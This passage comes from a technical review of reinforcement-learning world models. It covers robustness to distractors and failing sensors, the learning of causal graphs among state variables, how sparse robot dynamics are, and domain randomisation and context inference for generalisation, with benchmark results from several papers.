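Park and colleagues argue that world models are especially vulnerable, because an error in encoding the first image carries over into every later prediction. The mechanism is plausible, but DrQ-v2, which has no world model, scored about the same as the two standard world models. VIGOR overlays other pictures on half of the training images and trains the model's predictions to match encodings of images without the overlay. Overlaying all the images instead gave 48% of VIGOR's score on the Control Suite.

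Distractors are harder to ignore when they resemble the object that matters. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, added up to eight moving T-shaped blocks to Push-T without changing the real block's motion. Their own model, ConfigWM, receives a description of the relevant block, such as "gray T block". These are success rates in per cent:

| Extra blocks | LeWM, trained without them | LeWM, trained with the same number | ConfigWM |
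| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 49.3 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 40.7 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 36.7 |

A random policy succeeds 4.0% of the time, so a single extra block removed most of LeWM's ability, and training with extra blocks made it worse. (In the software of Maes and colleagues, too, success on Push-T fell rapidly once there were more than a few distracting squares.)

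The comparison favours ConfigWM in two ways. First, its encoder, though not its transition model, had already trained on matching pictures with and without distractors. Second, LeWM received no description of the relevant block, whose colour varied between trajectories. The block condition requires a single picture to determine the state of the task, which may not be possible with two similar blocks in view. LeWM could in principle have inferred which block responded to the pusher, but part of its failure may come from missing information.

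The description controlled what ConfigWM represented. When Shen and colleagues named the wrong object in it, average success across three tasks fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of a random policy. An object can be irrelevant in one task and essential in the next, so a representation that permanently discards it may be useless when the goal changes.

Bisimulation is also still used. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) replaced image reconstruction with a test of whether the model's internal state predicts rewards and the next internal state as well as the full history does. Their method had the best average return on a version of the Control Suite with strong distractions. On robot-arm tasks set in realistic rooms, its performance did not differ significantly from that of a version of DreamerV3 with more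 than three times as many parameters. Freed and colleagues note that their theory doesn't guarantee that distractors are removed, because a state that records everything also passes the test. They rely on the state's limited capacity to force out irrelevant details.

The type of background matters too. *StarWM* (2026) distinguishes ordinary video backgrounds from random ones that no model can predict. Ordinary videos are harder to filter out by looking for predictable patterns, because their motion is also predictable. Agents trained for 3 million steps with ordinary videos and 1 million with random backgrounds.

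Methods trained to ignore distractors work mainly on the kinds that appeared in training. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) instead proposes editing new distractors out of the image before it reaches the world model.

### Failing sensors

A missing or delayed image can hurt a robot model's performance more than an unfamiliar object. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models under 11 visual challenges, and no model did best on all of them. Missing camera views and outdated frames were among the most disruptive challenges. Covering the target object often lowered success only a little, which suggests that the models relied on where objects usually are. Covering the area where the robot touched the object lowered success much more.

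In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues studied how sensor failures affect DreamerV3. In a driving simulator, they corrupted up to five sensors with random noise, glare, unstable brightness or delays. The standard agent's score often fell to near zero or below as more sensors failed.

Their remedy measures how much a reading changes the model's estimate of the current state. This "surprise" is

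KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

where h summarises the past, x is the reading, p is the model's prediction of the internal state z before the reading, and q is its estimate afterwards. KL is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The agent looks for the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. It had also practised with missing sensors during training. It kept higher scores than the alternatives as sensors failed, although delays still hurt it. At least one sensor always worked.

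With only one sensor, the agent rejects images that its model reconstructs unusually badly and relies on its own predictions until a usable image arrives. A similar filter raised an overall video quality score for Cosmos Predict 2.5, a large video model, from 0.755 to 0.810 when 75% of the input frames were corrupted.

Choosing the least surprising sensors assumes that the physics has stayed the same. Suppose someone swaps in a heavy block, which moves by 2, but the model predicts 4. A working camera reports 2, while a faulty sensor happens to report 4. The agent would trust the faulty sensor because it agrees with the outdated prediction.

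## How can an agent learn which variables cause which?

In several of the experiments above, the researchers told the model which variables influence which. In the box-sweeping task, for instance, Pitis and colleagues specified when the hook and the boxes interact. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn this from data, which is easier if it starts with a list of meaningful variables, such as positions and masses, than if it has only camera images.

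### Removing one input at a time

Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors, A and B, and a clock. An ordinary neural network predicts the next angle of door A from everything in the state, including door B and the clock. If the clock happened to correlate with door A in training, the prediction can go wrong at an unfamiliar time of day. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) proposed Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), which finds and removes such inputs.

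CDL trains a separate predictor for each variable in the next state. To test whether variable i influences the next value of variable j, it compares two predictions of j. One uses the whole state and the action, and the other uses the same inputs without i. The measure is the conditional mutual information

CMI(i → j) = average of log [ p(next j | state, action) / p(next j | state without i, action) ]

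If this number exceeds a threshold, CDL draws an arrow from i to j. The action gets the same kind of test.

For 30 variables, CDL needs only 30 networks, whereas training a new one for every pair would take 900. A small network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the predictor takes the largest value at each position across all the inputs. Setting an input's numbers to minus infinity therefore removes it, so a single predictor can work with any subset of inputs. Wang and colleagues train each predictor with all the inputs, with one randomly chosen input missing, and with only the causes found so far.

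They prove that every arrow found by an ideal version of this test is a real direct cause, under five assumptions:

- The state includes everything relevant, so the next state depends only on the current state and action.
- Every variable influences its own next value.
- No variable influences another within the same time step.
- Given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of one another.
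- The data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent exactly where the graph implies it.

*Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2024) proves under similar assumptions that every real direct cause also passes the test. Recorded transitions then determine the whole graph. The agent doesn't need experiments to find an arrow's direction, because each arrow points from an earlier variable to a later one.

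The test would fail on the painted blocks, whose colour always matches their mass. A predictor that loses one of these variables can use the other and do just as well, so CDL would draw no arrow from either. If 10% of the blocks of each mass had the wrong colour, removing the mass would increase the loss by 0.33 nats per prediction (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), while removing the colour would not increase it. CDL would then correctly identify the mass as the cause.

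### Influences that rarely matter

The test averages over all the records, so it can miss a strong influence that rarely has an effect. Suppose an obstacle stops the block in one push out of a thousand, and its position determines exactly when. A predictor that doesn't receive this position can only assign every push a 0.1% chance of being blocked, which raises its average loss by just 0.008 nats. With a threshold of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues used in some of their tasks, CDL would miss the obstacle's influence. If the obstacle stopped one push in a hundred, the increase would be 0.056 nats and CDL would detect the influence.

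The simulated robot-arm task gave a similar result. The state consisted of 23 numbers describing the gripper, a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that drifted at random, and three markers that touched nothing. CDL classified 90.2% of the 552 possible arrows correctly. Of the arrows it drew, 98% were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones. These figures imply about 135 real arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have been about 75% accurate. CDL tended to miss the effects of the fixed and drifting cubes, which can block the gripper but rarely did.

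Even these scores are somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the final threshold by comparing the learned graph with the true one, which an agent could not do.

### What the agent can leave out of the state

Once it has a graph, CDL divides the state variables into three groups:

- Controllable variables, which the action affects directly or indirectly. Both doors belong here.
- Action-relevant variables, which the agent can't change but which influence the controllable ones. An example is a fixed obstacle that may block a door.
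- Action-irrelevant variables, such as the clock.

CDL drops the action-irrelevant variables. Bisimulation, described earlier, keeps only what matters for one reward, so an agent that has learned to open door A may have lost the information it needs to open door B. CDL keeps the information about both doors. It fails only when the reward depends on a variable it has dropped, such as the time of day if the agent is rewarded for opening a door at 1 p.m.

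This flexibility requires a larger state. In a building with 50 doors, CDL keeps all 50 in its state even if the task involves only one. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this with a method that also learns the reward function and uses it to derive a smaller abstraction for each task.

### How well CDL transferred

Wang and colleagues also used a simulated "chemistry" environment with ten objects. When the agent changes one object's colour, others may change colour too, according to a hidden causal graph. The objects' positions vary at random and have no effect on colour. After training, Wang and colleagues drew the positions from a distribution 100,000 times as wide as the original.

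CDL predicted the colours about as well after the change as before. The accuracy of models that used every input fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex settings. With the simplest graph, CDL was right 97.3% of the time both before and after. The accuracy of a method that allowed each variable only one cause fell from 88.0% to 35.7%.

Less extreme changes did less damage. With the simplest graph, a graph neural network that used every object stayed close to CDL even when the positions were 10,000 times as spread out as in training. With the other two graphs, it stayed close at 1,000 times.

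In the robot-arm environment, agents that planned with CDL's model and reduced state learned to lift and stack the cube from less data than the alternatives. They also earned the highest rewards when the markers were in unfamiliar positions.

All these tests changed variables that had no effect on what the model had to predict, much like painting a light block red. None of them used a heavier cube or a more slippery table.

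### Sharing arrows between similar objects

The time needed to test every possible arrow grows as n³, where n is the number of variables, because there are about n² arrows and each test takes time proportional to n. Yu and colleagues reduce this time by grouping objects into classes. In their example from the video game StarCraft, there are two marines and three alien creatures called zerglings. Each unit has a health, a position and an action, which makes 15 inputs, 10 next-state variables and 150 possible arrows.

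If all marines follow the same rules, and so do all zerglings, the agent needs to test only 36 general rules, such as whether a zergling's position affects a marine's health. The number of rules stays at 36 even with 50 units of each kind, when there would be 60,000 possible arrows in the causal graph. The method assumes that swapping two zerglings makes no difference to a marine, and it requires someone to supply the classes.

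### Learning the variables from images

A camera image doesn't come with a list of variables. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (VCD; Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) learns the variables and the graph together. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of latent variables, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Each latent variable has its own transition mechanism.

VCD learns from an original environment and several altered ones. It knows which environment each recording comes from but not what changed there. Besides the mechanisms, it learns the probabilities of two kinds of on/off switch. A graph switch determines whether one variable is an input to another's mechanism. A change switch determines whether a variable has a new mechanism in a given environment or reuses the original one. Training maximises

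fit to the data − λ_G · (number of arrows) − λ_I · (number of changed mechanisms)

where λ_G and λ_I set the strength of the two penalties. Lei and colleagues assume that the changes leave the graph and the camera as they were.

The penalty on arrows also helps the encoder learn useful variables. Suppose a ball moves around a box with a wall at x = 3. The ball's next horizontal position depends on x and the horizontal push, but not on y. If the model instead stored u = x + y and v = x − y, it would need both to predict whether the ball will hit the wall, and both would change when the ball bounced. The coordinates x and y need fewer arrows, so the penalty favours them. In the experiments, one of VCD's latent variables tracked a particle's horizontal position. The corresponding variable in RSSM, a standard recurrent world model, tracked the same particle but was not aligned with either axis.

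The training data came from a simulation of four particles that attracted or repelled one another while the agent pushed one of them. The five altered environments included changes such as a stronger spring, a heavier particle or a particle confined to a line. Lei and colleagues compared VCD with a single RSSM for all the environments and with a separate RSSM transition model for each. VCD predicted better than the single RSSM and as well as the separate models when the inputs were linear mixtures of the true positions, and better than both when the inputs were images.

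They then confined particle 1 to a horizontal line, which had not happened in training. VCD kept its old mechanisms except where a change switch turned on. From one trajectory of mixed positions, it identified a single changed variable, which matched the particle's vertical position. With little data, it predicted much better than the other models, which had to adjust or relearn their entire transition function. All the models improved with more data.

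This advantage depends on most mechanisms staying the same. If a change affected every particle, VCD would have little to reuse.

### Adding a causal layer to an existing world model

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, insert a causal layer between a world model's encoder and its transition model. They adapted it from CausalVAE, a method for learning causal relations among the factors in still images. The layer contains a matrix A whose entries give the strength of each arrow, and training includes the penalty

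tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − d

where A ∘ A squares each entry, tr adds up the diagonal and d is the number of variables. Powers of the matrix add up the strengths of paths through the graph, and the diagonal contains the paths that return to their starting point. The penalty is therefore zero only if the graph has no cycles.

Ding and colleagues train the model in three stages. They first train the encoder and transition model, then freeze both while training the causal layer, and finally retrain the transition model on a blend of the original and causal features. Where possible, they also train the causal layer to match the simulator's true state, so it doesn't learn from images alone. In one test without this extra information, the model's accuracy at identifying the actual next state fell from 91% to 9%.

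The counterfactual test changed a state variable, such as the position of one body, and simulated what would have happened next. The model had to pick the resulting state from a set of candidates. The table gives the average share of correct choices over eight world models.

| Environment | Without the causal layer | With it | Models that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 of 8 |
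| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 of 8 |
| Flat shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 of 8 |

The largest gains were in the gravity task, where one model rose from 11% to 41%. But the layer sometimes made models much worse at predicting the actual next state. One chemistry model's accuracy on this fell from 99.5% to 16.0%.

The causal layer may not be the main reason for the gains. In another gravity experiment, a graph neural network scored 11.5% on its own and 31.0% with the full method. When Ding and colleagues kept the new training procedure but bypassed the causal layer, the network still scored 27.7%, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained. The full method was no better than the original network (52.2 against 53.0) on a measure that gives partial credit for ranking the right answer near the top.

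Ding and colleagues report that the learned arrows broadly match the law of gravity. An exact match is impossible because each body's position affects the velocities of the others, which in turn affect their positions, and a single acyclic matrix over these variables cannot represent such cycles. A model could instead represent these influences with arrows from one time step to the next.

### Changing the causal graph on purpose

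Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) introduced the chemistry environment in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*. They built a benchmark that lets the experimenter choose the causal graph, to see which graphs are hard to learn from images. In a "collider" graph, several objects influence one. In a "chain", each object influences the next, and in a "full" graph, each object influences all those after it. A second environment has blocks of different weights on a grid, and heavier blocks can push lighter ones.

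One study trained four kinds of world model on images from a random policy. Two kinds of autoencoder represented the scene as a whole. A graph neural network represented each object separately and considered every pair, while a modular network also had directed connections between objects.

The models that separated objects usually did better, and the modular network performed best in larger scenes. Even so, its score for ranking the true state ten steps ahead above other candidates fell from over 90 with three weighted blocks to about 50 with five. In the chemistry environment, chain and full graphs were much harder than colliders, where a change to one object affects at most one other.

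Good predictions didn't guarantee success at tasks. In the block environment, most models had fairly good ranking scores, but many did only slightly better than a random policy at moving the blocks to their goals. The AnyGoal results followed a similar pattern. Ke and colleagues evaluated predictions and rewards but not learned graphs, so the modular network may have done well because it separated objects, whether or not it found the right causes.

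The weighted blocks are also a hard case for CDL. Ke and colleagues describe a graph with arrows only from heavier to lighter blocks, but Wang and colleagues point out that a light block at the edge of the grid can stop a heavy one, so every block can influence every other. CDL recovered this graph perfectly, but it had no advantage over an ordinary model because every input was necessary.

The chain graph raises a different problem because the right graph depends on the length of a time step. A colour change passes down the whole chain within one step, so an object's new colour depends on the preceding object's new colour rather than its old one. As Wang and colleagues note, the graph from one step to the next therefore has no arrows between the objects, only arrows from the action to each object.

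This also breaks CDL's assumption that the next values are independent. Suppose the agent turns object 1 red, then object 2 becomes red or blue with equal probability, and object 3 copies object 2. Objects 2 and 3 always match, but a model that predicts each colour separately gives a 50% chance that they differ.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Random actions can give an agent very few examples of the interactions it most needs. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the agent for finding transitions that a predictor given all the inputs predicts better than one given only the known causes, because the difference suggests that the causal graph is missing an arrow. In the robot-arm task, this reward led to a graph accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 89.1% when the agent chose randomly among the same skills.

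Rewarding large prediction errors gave 88.9%. That agent kept moving the movable cube, whose motion was hard to predict, and neglected the other two.

Which variables cause which can depend on the situation. Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, but a single fixed graph must include an arrow from the push to the door in both cases. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns several graphs and a rule for choosing between them. An encoder assigns each state to the closest of several learned prototypes, and each prototype has its own table of arrow probabilities.

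The agent earns a reward for reaching states where the arrows are uncertain:

reward = Σ H(probability of each arrow in the current graph)

where H is the entropy. An arrow with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 nats, while one with probability 0.99 contributes only 0.06. The agent then sets a variable to a new value, compares predictions with and without this intervention, and adjusts the arrow probabilities. In principle this avoids the trap of the unpredictable cube, because an object can move unpredictably even when its causes are well known.

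Zhao and colleagues tested their method in a version of the chemistry environment whose graph depended on the objects' state. They corrupted the values of two objects and measured how often each method predicted the colours correctly. Their method scored 63.2%. FCDL, an earlier method that also learns several graphs, scored 57.8%, and CDL, which learns a single graph, scored 35.6%. The two multi-graph methods' scores varied by 10 to 14 points over eight runs, so the difference between them could be due to chance. In a robot-arm task with magnetic objects, the average rewards were 3.19 for their method, 2.77 for FCDL and 1.10 for CDL.

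The interventions did not always help. Removing the step that checks arrows by intervening lowered the score from 63.2% to 48.3% in one setting but raised it slightly in another, from 49.8% to 50.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can require a lot of resources and that an agent may be unable to reach some states.

### What each kind of data can determine

Snapshots of blocks, with no record of what came first, fit "mass causes colour" and "colour causes mass" equally well. With three variables, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent once we know B. The remaining orientation, A → B ← C, does not. Observation alone can therefore determine which variables have an arrow between them and where two unconnected causes share an effect, but it can leave other directions open. Graphs that agree on these two points form a Markov equivalence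 class.

Known interventions can settle the remaining directions. If someone repaints a block and its mass stays the same, colour doesn't cause mass. Zhao and colleagues state that the graph can be recovered if, for every arrow, some experiment intervenes on exactly one of its two ends. For three variables in a row, an experiment on the middle one is enough. An experiment that always changes A and B together doesn't show which way the arrow between them points.

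With unknown interventions, the learner knows that something changed but not what. When the workshop started making more heavy blocks, the model in which mass causes colour needed one new mechanism, while the model in which colour causes mass needed two. A learner that assumes only one mechanism changed can therefore infer the direction, but if both might have changed, it can't. The problem is easier when the state variables and the graph are already known, because the learner can re-estimate each mechanism and see which differs, provided that the old and new data cover the same inputs.

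VCD extends this idea to latent variables, but Lei and colleagues don't prove that it finds the right variables or the right changes. Kori and Russo, who accept differences that don't affect a model's intended use, list the acceptable ones for each part of a world model:

| Part of the model | What may remain undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Latent state as a whole | An invertible linear mixture and a shift, or only order, scale and shift under stronger assumptions |
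| Objects | The order in which the model stores them |
| Relations between objects | The same reordering, with a possible change of scale and shift |
| Causal graph, from observation alone | The directions that vary within its Markov equivalence class |

Zhao and colleagues' method learns situations whose labels can likewise be swapped. If there are more labels than real situations, several labels may refer to the same situation.

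Such differences are harmless if the entire model reflects them consistently. Suppose a model stores the block's position x as z = 2x + 1. The law x' = x + a becomes z' = z + 2a, and a goal at x = 4 becomes z = 9. The best pushes stay the same. If the designer forgets to convert the goal and leaves it at 4, the planner will push the block toward x = 1.5. Kori and Russo conclude that the best policies of two models correspond if the transitions, actions and rewards all follow the same conversion.

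Interventions are harder to define on a mixture of variables. If z = x + y, setting z doesn't determine whether the block moves along x or y.

Ding and colleagues prove that their causal layer can recover the true graph, but they assume unlimited data, perfect optimisation and an exact match between the layer's output and the simulator's true state. That last assumption supplies the variables, which are the hardest part to learn from images. The standard results also assume that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones. (Richens and Everitt start from different evidence and recover a causal model from an agent's policies.)

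### Are the dynamics of robots sparse?

Removing unnecessary inputs helps only if many inputs are unnecessary. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether many are in eight common benchmark tasks with simulated robots. Their results are the main challenge to methods that look for one sparse causal graph.

They used the simulator's own equations instead of a learned model. For each pair of state variables, they calculated the derivative of the first variable's next value with respect to the second's current value. This derivative is zero in every state if the second variable has no influence on the first. They collected states by running trained agents with added noise, and counted the derivatives whose absolute value stayed below 10⁻¹² in every collected state.

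| Task | State variables | Possible arrows | Derivatives that were always zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Running cheetah | 18 | 324 | 17 |
| Two-link arm | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Finger spinning an object | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Finger turning an object | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Running walker | 18 | 324 | 17 |
| Swimmer | 16 | 256 | 30 |

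None of the derivatives with respect to the actions was zero in every state the agents visited. A derivative that was zero in all of those states might be nonzero in others, so the counts of such zeros are upper limits on how sparse the graphs can be.

The cheetah's horizontal position probably affects its own next value but not how the rest of its body moves, which would account for exactly 17 missing arrows. The swimmer has two such coordinates, which would account for 2 × 15 = 30. If so, the only global sparsity in these two tasks is that the robot's location doesn't affect how the rest of its body moves. This is still useful to know, as the FourRooms experiments showed, but it is much less sparsity than in a graph where each variable has only a few causes.

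Pandaram and colleagues found sparsity that depended on the situation. When the robot finger was away from the object, half of the derivatives were zero, but during contact none were. In the ball-and-cup task, more derivatives were zero when the string was slack than when it was taut. These patterns usually lasted for several steps.

An ordinary neural network trained on the same tasks reproduced very few of the zeros. A penalty on all its derivatives produced more zeros but worse predictions. A penalty on only the derivatives that should be zero didn't make predictions worse, but it requires knowing the true equations. None of the penalties significantly improved predictions of the next state. The experiments didn't include an intervention, so they don't show whether the right zeros would help a model transfer.

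The findings affect the methods above in different ways:

- CDL and its 2024 successor learn one graph for all situations. CDL doesn't penalise arrows, so it can still be correct when the dynamics are dense, but it loses its advantage.
- VCD also learns a single graph, and its penalty on arrows could remove weak influences that are real.
- Yu and colleagues' method uses one graph too, but it saves computation because objects of the same class behave alike, even if many arrows are present.
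- MoCoDA and Zhao and colleagues' method need sparsity only within each situation, which is what Pandaram and colleagues found.
- Ding and colleagues' causal layer rules out cycles, which is a separate assumption.

Most of the eight tasks involve a single jointed body, where moving one part pulls on the others. Scenes with separate objects can have sparser graphs. In Wang and colleagues' robot-arm task, only about a quarter of the possible arrows were real. Pandaram and colleagues object that this scene included objects the robot could not move, so its graph may be sparser than a typical task's. In a warehouse, most boxes don't touch one another at any given moment, so the graph for that moment would be sparse. But any box could eventually hit any other, so a graph that had to cover every moment would be dense.

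With a cutoff of 10⁻¹², even influences far too weak to affect a plan count as arrows, so a model might be able to ignore many of them with little effect on planning. CDL's threshold removes weak influences, but it is based on an average, so it can also remove the influence of a rare collision that determines whether a plan succeeds.

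## Can varied training data replace explicit causal structure?

Learning an explicit causal graph takes effort and may save little when nearly every variable influences every other, which Pandaram and colleagues found to be the case for most of the robots they examined. An alternative is to train one flexible network on many MDPs from the family and leave the causal structure implicit.

There is a good argument that varied training data can replace explicit causal structure. If a shortcut such as colour fails in some training environments, relying on it raises the training error, so ordinary training tends to remove it. This approach doesn't require anyone to list the variables, test for causal links between them or assume that the causal graph is sparse, and it also works on raw images.

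### Domain randomisation as intervention

Domain randomisation means drawing the simulator's settings at random for each training episode. To see why it works, return to the workshop that paints light blocks blue and heavy ones red. For a push of 4, every model of the form

predicted movement = 3 + w·L + (1 − w)·B

fits the workshop's records, where L is +1 for a light block and −1 for a heavy one, and B is +1 for blue and −1 for red. Now a colleague repaints each block according to a coin flip. This is a soft intervention on colour. Half of the blocks now have the wrong colour, and for those the prediction is off by 2(1 − w). The mean squared error is 2(1 − w)², which is zero only at w = 1, so the best model ignores colour.

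In principle, repainting even a few blocks would be enough to make the model rely on mass alone. If a fraction q of the blocks have the wrong colour, the error is 4q(1 − w)², which is still zero only at w = 1. But with q = 0.01, a model that gives mass and colour equal weight has an error of just 0.01, so training pushes w only weakly towards 1. With the coin flip (q = 0.5), the same model's error is 0.5.

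If the mass is hidden, the coin flip also removes a clue that would help the model wherever the workshop's rule still holds.

Training data can rule out irrelevant features without including every combination of their values. Suppose the blocks have 20 irrelevant features with two values each, which makes over a million combinations. If coin flips set every feature, the correlation between mass and any one of them is typically only about 0.05 in 400 records. Those records are enough to show that no single feature has a large effect of its own.

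Randomising the mass has a different purpose, because mass does affect motion. Blocks with masses of 1, 1.5 and 2 rule out the formula a(3 − m)/2, which is right at 1 and 2 but predicts movement of 0.75a instead of 0.67a at 1.5. More masses between 1 and 2 determine the law more precisely in that range, but many formulas remain possible at m = 4.

Domain randomisation also uses causal knowledge, but puts it in the data instead of the model. The simulator's designer had to decide that colour and mass were separate settings and vary them independently. If the simulator had drawn a material for each block, with pine always yellow and light and oak always brown and heavy, colour and mass would be perfectly correlated even after a million draws.

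### Compromise or inference?

A policy trained on many contexts can either learn one action that is tolerable in all of them or learn to infer which context it is in.

Suppose a robot has to move a block by exactly 2 with each push. The block's mass is hidden, equally likely to be 1 or 2, and fixed for an episode of 20 pushes. If the robot has no memory and always pushes with the same force, the force with the lowest mean squared error is 2.4, which moves a light block by 2.4 and a heavy one by 1.2. The mean squared error is 0.4 per push, which adds up to 8 over the episode. A robot with memory can also start with 2.4, but the result reveals the mass, so it gets the other 19 pushes exactly right and its total for the episode is 0.4.

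The *CausalWorld* agents that learned nothing under full randomisation may have been stuck looking for such a compromise, since they could not observe the settings. A recurrent world model can avoid this by inferring the mass from earlier pushes in the same episode. It can learn to do so without mass labels, because it needs the information from those pushes to predict the next movement well across many episodes.

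### When the agent knows the context

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, tested how far randomisation alone takes DreamerV3. They compared four agents:

- One trained in a single default context.
- One trained on 100 random contexts without being told which, which is plain domain randomisation.
- One that received the true context as part of each observation.
- One with a contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM), which feeds the true context into the world model's transition function at every step, and into the policy.

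The last two differ when the model imagines a future. An imagined future contains no new observations, so the third agent's model has to keep the context in its memory, while the cRSSM receives it again at each step.

The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot walk. A score of 1 matches an expert trained in a similar context, and 0 matches a random policy.

| What varied | Test contexts | Single context | Randomised | Context in observation | cRSSM |
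| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole length, from images | Inside training range | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Outside | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Walker's motor strength, from images | Inside | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | Outside | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Walker's gravity and motor strength, from state variables | Inside | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Outside | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

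Within the training range, agents trained with plain randomisation did nearly as well as agents that were given the context. Every method did worse outside that range, where the true context helped in some settings but not others. When both of the walker's properties varied, the randomised agent beat both agents that were given those properties.

Most of the failure on new pole lengths came from unfamiliar images, since the lengths themselves hardly made balancing harder. When the agents received state variables instead of images, even the agent trained on a single pole length scored 0.995 outside the range. Prasanna and colleagues also examined how the models reconstructed images of a pole longer than any in training. Reconstructions from the model with the context in its observations showed the longest familiar pole, while the cRSSM tried to add pixels on top.

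### Inferring the context from recent experience

A robot seldom has a sensor for friction or gravity. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, therefore added a context encoder to DreamerV3. Their method, DALI, works as follows:

1. The encoder takes the last K observations and actions and compresses them into eight numbers, z.
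2. A small network predicts the next observation from the current observation, the action and z.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of this prediction.
4. DreamerV3's world model receives z as an additional input.

For a block, z has to encode something equivalent to the mass, because the next position depends on the mass as well as the current position and the push. Some versions of DALI add a second loss that requires z and the world model's internal state to be linearly predictable from each other. This prevents z from collapsing to a constant.

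Röder and colleagues argue that plain randomisation overloads DreamerV3's recurrent memory, which has a fixed size and has to hold the context, the current motion and noise. They prove that a short window is enough to identify the context if the agent explores enough for different contexts to produce different trajectories, and if observations far apart in time are nearly independent. In their example, about 64 steps of a 1,000-step episode suffice. The proof doesn't cover how well the resulting policy performs. A companion result is that DreamerV3's memory must lose part of the context, but that bound is vacuous when the context contains less information than the memory can hold, which seems likely when the context is just gravity and one other number.

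The main tests used the walker and Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. In training, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 and string length from 0.15 to 0.45. The tests outside the training ranges used gravity as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6, and string lengths from 0.03 to 0.6. The walker's motor strength ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 in the tests. A third task used a four-legged robot.

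Inside the training range, all the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on Ball-in-Cup and between 0.94 and 0.97 on the walker. The next table gives scores outside that range, including those of the better version of DALI and the better of two agents that received the true context. The figures for randomised DreamerV3 in the first three rows are calculated from the percentage gains that Röder and colleagues report.

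| Task | Randomised DreamerV3 | DALI | True context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball-in-Cup, state variables | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Ball-in-Cup, images | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Walker, state variables | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Four-legged robot, state variables | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

On Ball-in-Cup from images, DALI nearly doubled plain randomisation's very low score, but a randomly chosen DALI run beats a randomly chosen run of plain randomisation only somewhat more than 60% of the time. Results also depend on the version of DALI. Another version scored 0.33 on the four-legged robot, about the same as the better agent with the true context. An agent with the true context came first on the walker with images (0.78 against 0.76), and agents with the true context also led in three of the four tests where one property was outside the training range and the other inside.

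Surprisingly, an inferred context can beat the true one. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true values overfit to those in training. A more specific possibility is that an encoder that learns from motion can exploit familiar motion even when the true values are outside the training range. For small swings, a pendulum's period depends only on the string's length divided by gravity. A string of 0.6 under gravity of 19.6 therefore has almost the same period as the default string of 0.3 under gravity of 9.81, although 0.6 and 19.6 are both outside the training range.

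A test of DALI's imagined futures fits this explanation. Röder and colleagues changed one of the eight numbers, keeping the starting observation the same and setting all actions to zero. The imagined ball then swung faster and less far, as if gravity had increased and the string had become shorter. The one number had captured both properties together. That may help with prediction, but it would make it harder to change only the string's length in the model.

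### Adding variables when the old ones are not enough

DALI's eight numbers can represent only the kinds of change the encoder learned to recognise in training. If someone puts a brick on the table, a model trained without obstacles may have no value of z that fits. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed CSR, a method that can enlarge the model. CSR extends the approach of *AdaRL*, which uses change factors to describe how environments differ.

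When a new task arrives, CSR first re-estimates only the change factors and keeps the rest of the model fixed. If the prediction error falls below the final error on the first task, as it should when a block is just heavier, the old variables are enough. Otherwise, CSR adds new state variables and trains the new parts of the network. It searches for how many to add by checking how much they improve prediction. A penalty on arrows then prunes variables that the current task doesn't need.

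Yang and colleagues tested CSR on a sequence of four pole-balancing tasks with a maximum score of 500.

| Task | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Training steps CSR needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| New cart masses and gravity | 398 | 468 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Friction on the track, which also varies | 312 | 410 | 500 | 4,000 |
| More forces to choose from | 356 | 408 | 500 | 10,000 |

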